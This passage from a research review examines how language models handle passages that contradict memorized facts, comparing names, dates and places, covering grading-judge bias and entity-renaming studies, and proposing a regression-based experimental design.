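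The grading error could also vary by entity type. When the reference was a random wrong answer, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on PopQA and by 49 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that PopQA is easier because it consists largely of "who" questions, which still make sense when one person replaces another. They compare datasets rather than entity types, so it is unclear whether judges reject false years more often than false names. Telling GPT-4o to grade only by the reference reduced the loss on Natural Questions from 37 to 23 points.

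Even an unbiased judge may have instructions that treat entity types differently. Lee and colleagues used a grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which instructs the judge to accept misspelled names, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for Hyung Won Chung. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the expected answer. Both rules are reasonable, but a slightly wrong name is more likely to pass than a slightly wrong number.

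The choice of judge can also change the size of an effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same sentences, but the penalty for altered facts was more than three times as large with DeepSeek (0.177 points on a five-point scale, against 0.049 with Kimi).

Kimi is the more credible of the two judges. On a sample that the researchers had not used to tune the grading prompt, it matched the human annotator's score 71% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had looked acceptable on the tuning sample, where 81% of its scores were within one point of the human score. But Kimi scored true facts 0.35 points higher than humans did, and altered ones 0.16 points higher. The 0.19-point gap between those biases is much larger than the 0.049-point effect, so the judge's bias could explain the whole effect.

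The paper also quotes two cases in which Llama 4 Scout rejected a false date. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, the model gave the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born. These two replies are weak evidence that models defend dates especially strongly, because they can't show how often this happens and both false dates were absurd.

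Overall agreement with human judges does not rule out such problems. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues mentioned earlier, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.79 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. A judge could reach 0.79 by doing very well on names and badly on dates, so researchers who compare types should report agreement for each type.

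### Changing a name without contradicting the model

A model may fail to give the substitute answer because the new name or number is hard to pick out of the passage. To measure this, researchers need a control in which the answer is equally unfamiliar but doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. The alias test by Longpre and colleagues was one such control, and even in that test at least 15% of the replies matched neither the original name nor the alias.

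Studies of entity renaming come close to this control and show that types can differ for reasons unrelated to stored answers. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the answer's name throughout the passage and the question. Its models could answer only by selecting words from the passage. The table shows how far accuracy fell for one of them, BERT, when the new names came from databases of real names.

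| Type of answer | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 19.0 points |
| Organization | 1.3 points | 3.0 points | 16.8 points |
| Country, state or city | 5.0 points | 11.9 points | 36.3 points |

Places were hardest for the model in all three datasets. The losses were also much larger on TriviaQA, where the training passages don't always contain enough evidence for the answer. Yan and colleagues suggest that such training teaches models to rely on what they associate with a name. Replacing real names with random letters lowered BERT's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.4% to 25.4% for all entity types combined.

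Renaming an entity can still contradict a fact the model has stored. If a trivia question is about who wrote a famous novel and the passage gives the author a new name, the model may still recall the real one. Invented people and places are a cleaner control because the model has no stored facts about them, yet models did worse on the fully fictitious documents in *MemoReason*.

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced names in SQuAD 2.0 with African ones and reached a different conclusion, describing persons as especially challenging. Their figures don't clearly support this. Replacing all six types of name lowered BERT-large's accuracy from 80.8% to 79.3%. When they left one type at a time unchanged, accuracy recovered to 80.6% for organizations, 80.2% for locations and 80.1% for persons. By this measure, organizations were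 hardest, but the differences are tiny.

Siro and Ajayi's choice of names also makes the types hard to compare. They avoided people's first names, many of which were English, and chose organizations that were mostly small and local. A model may have had trouble with these names because they were rare, whatever their type. People were also the most common type in the test questions, so replacing their names changed more of the text.

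The small overall loss combines a larger loss on some questions with a gain on others. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 71.5% on questions with an answer in the passage, but rose from 82.3% to 87.1% on questions without one, apparently because the model predicted more often that there was no answer. In a conflict experiment, those extra no-answer predictions would count as other answers.

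Neither study renamed dates, so neither provides a baseline for years. Researchers could create one by writing passages about invented people that give a birth year, a birthplace and a teacher's name, and asking a model for each detail. Suppose the model gives the passage's answer for 95% of years and 80% of places when the people are invented. When the people are real and the passage is false, it does so for 85% of years and 75% of places. The model follows false places less often than false years, but contradicting the facts lowers its rate of giving the passage's answer by only 5 points for places, compared with 10 for years.

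### A design that could separate the explanations

None of the published experiments described so far separates the effect of entity type from all the other explanations. The following proposed design is meant to do so.

Researchers would take questions about the five entity types and pair each question with five false answers, one of each type. This gives 25 combinations of original and substitute type. The five same-type combinations, which the 2021 type-swap matrix left out, would let researchers distinguish the effect of a wrong type from the effect of a wrong value.

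Researchers comparing entity types should match the questions on baseline recall and the same-type substitutes on plausibility. Using several facts about the same people or places would make the match closer. Researchers should also assign the substitute types themselves. In *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a language model wrote the conflicts, and changes to numbers and dates were the most common on average, so an overall rate from such a dataset reflects those types more than names.

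Each question should appear in several wordings, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording had large effects. The prompt should also keep the rates away from 0% and 100%.

A logistic regression could then estimate the separate effects:

log [ P(original) / P(substitute) ] = β₀ + β[type of a] + γ[type of a′] + δm + λr

r = log [ P(a | q) / P(a′ | q) ]

The left side is the log odds that the model gives the original answer a instead of the substitute a′. The β and γ terms are the effects of the original and substitute types, compared with persons. The variable m is 1 if the two types differ and 0 if they are the same, so δ measures the effect of a mismatch. The variable r measures how much more probability the model assigned to a than to a′ before it was given the passage. It reflects both the model's prior knowledge of the original answer and the substitute's plausibility under the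 model.

If β for dates were 0.5, for example, the odds of keeping the original answer would be about 1.65 times as high for a date as for a person, with everything else equal. A 20% chance of keeping it for a person would correspond to about a 29% chance for a date.

| Explanation | What the regression or control should show |
|---|---|
| Models hold on to dates as such | β for dates stays positive after the other terms are included |
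| Models reject answers of the wrong type | δ is large, and the β terms are close to zero |
| Models know the tested dates better | β for dates shrinks toward zero when r is included |
| Dates are harder to pick out of a passage | The same gap appears with invented people and places |

If the data included only type swaps, m would always be 1 and researchers could not separate δ from β₀. The equation also assumes that every mismatch has the same effect. The 2021 results suggest otherwise, because the model reverted more often when a name replaced a number than when one kind of name replaced another. With enough data, researchers could replace δ with a separate term for each pair of types.

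The left side of the equation uses the same two counts as the memorization ratio, so it also excludes replies that match neither answer. A second equation with P(other) in place of P(original) would show whether a type mainly produces such replies. The analysis also has to account for prompts that share a question, since 25 replies about five questions contain less information than 25 replies about 25 different questions.

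Jeripity Venkata's regression is a partial precedent. It accounted for repeated questions and found that each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's page views lowered the odds of following the passage by 31% to 40%. But popularity was its only predictor, and the factors he says he did not control for include the kind of fact and whether the model knew the answer.

The proposed experiment would not need to be very large. With 200 questions per type and three wordings, it would take 15,000 prompts per model. Jeripity Venkata paid about $95 for 8,970, so at the same average price, each model would cost about $160. Estimating r would be harder. Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, and a model may never produce an unlikely substitute on its own, even if researchers repeat the question many times.

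### Figures that change in retelling

Readers should check a figure quoted in a later paper's introduction against the original. For example, Jeripity Venkata writes that Longpre and colleagues found seven models ignored the document 47% of the time, but the 2021 paper contains neither that percentage nor a group of seven models. His reference list also credits the paper to three co-authors who did not work on it.

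His arithmetic suggests that 47% is really the share of replies that followed the passage and gave the substitute answer. He compares the figure with a later study in which models followed the passage 96% of the time, and calls the difference a gap of 49 points. If the older models had instead ignored the passage 47% of the time, they could have followed it up to 53% of the time, and the gap could be as small as 43 points.

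Other papers keep the general direction of the finding but drop its conditions. The 2021 study tested small models fine-tuned for question answering, and after same-type substitution its main model gave the new answer more often than the original. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites the study for the claim that large language models often fail to override memorized facts when the context contradicts them.

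The "at least 83%" figure for dates and numbers is also easy to distort. It covers cases where a name replaced the date or number, and if a summary omits that condition, readers could think models ignored 83% of corrected years.

### Is keeping the original answer a fault?

Even a well-measured difference doesn't show which type a model handles better, because keeping the original answer is a mistake if the passage is an update and correct if the passage is false. The share of conflicts that a model gets right is

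C = uF + (1 − u)K

where u is the share of conflicts in which the passage is right, F is how often the model adopts the passage's answer in those cases, and K is how often it keeps its own correct answer in the rest.

Suppose a model keeps its own answer in 60% of conflicts over years and 20% of conflicts over names, whether or not the passage is right, and otherwise gives the passage's answer. If the passage is right in 10% of the conflicts over years and the model's own answer is right in the rest, the model gets 58% of them right. It would get 26% right if it kept its answer as rarely as it does for names. For names of current office holders, the passage might be right in 80% of conflicts. The model would then get 68% right by keeping its answer 20% of the time, and 44% by keeping it 60% of the time. If the passage is right in half of the conflicts, the model gets 50% right however often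 it keeps its answer.

To compare how well a model handles two entity types, researchers therefore need both true updates and false changes for each type. A model that can tell true updates from false changes will have a high F and a high K. An experiment that uses only false passages measures K but not F.

How well the models did on the birth years that Paraselli and colleagues tested depends on the standard. Judged by factual accuracy, they did very badly, because they rarely kept the original year and every false year they adopted was an error. If the task had been to report what the passage said, nearly all the same replies would have been correct.
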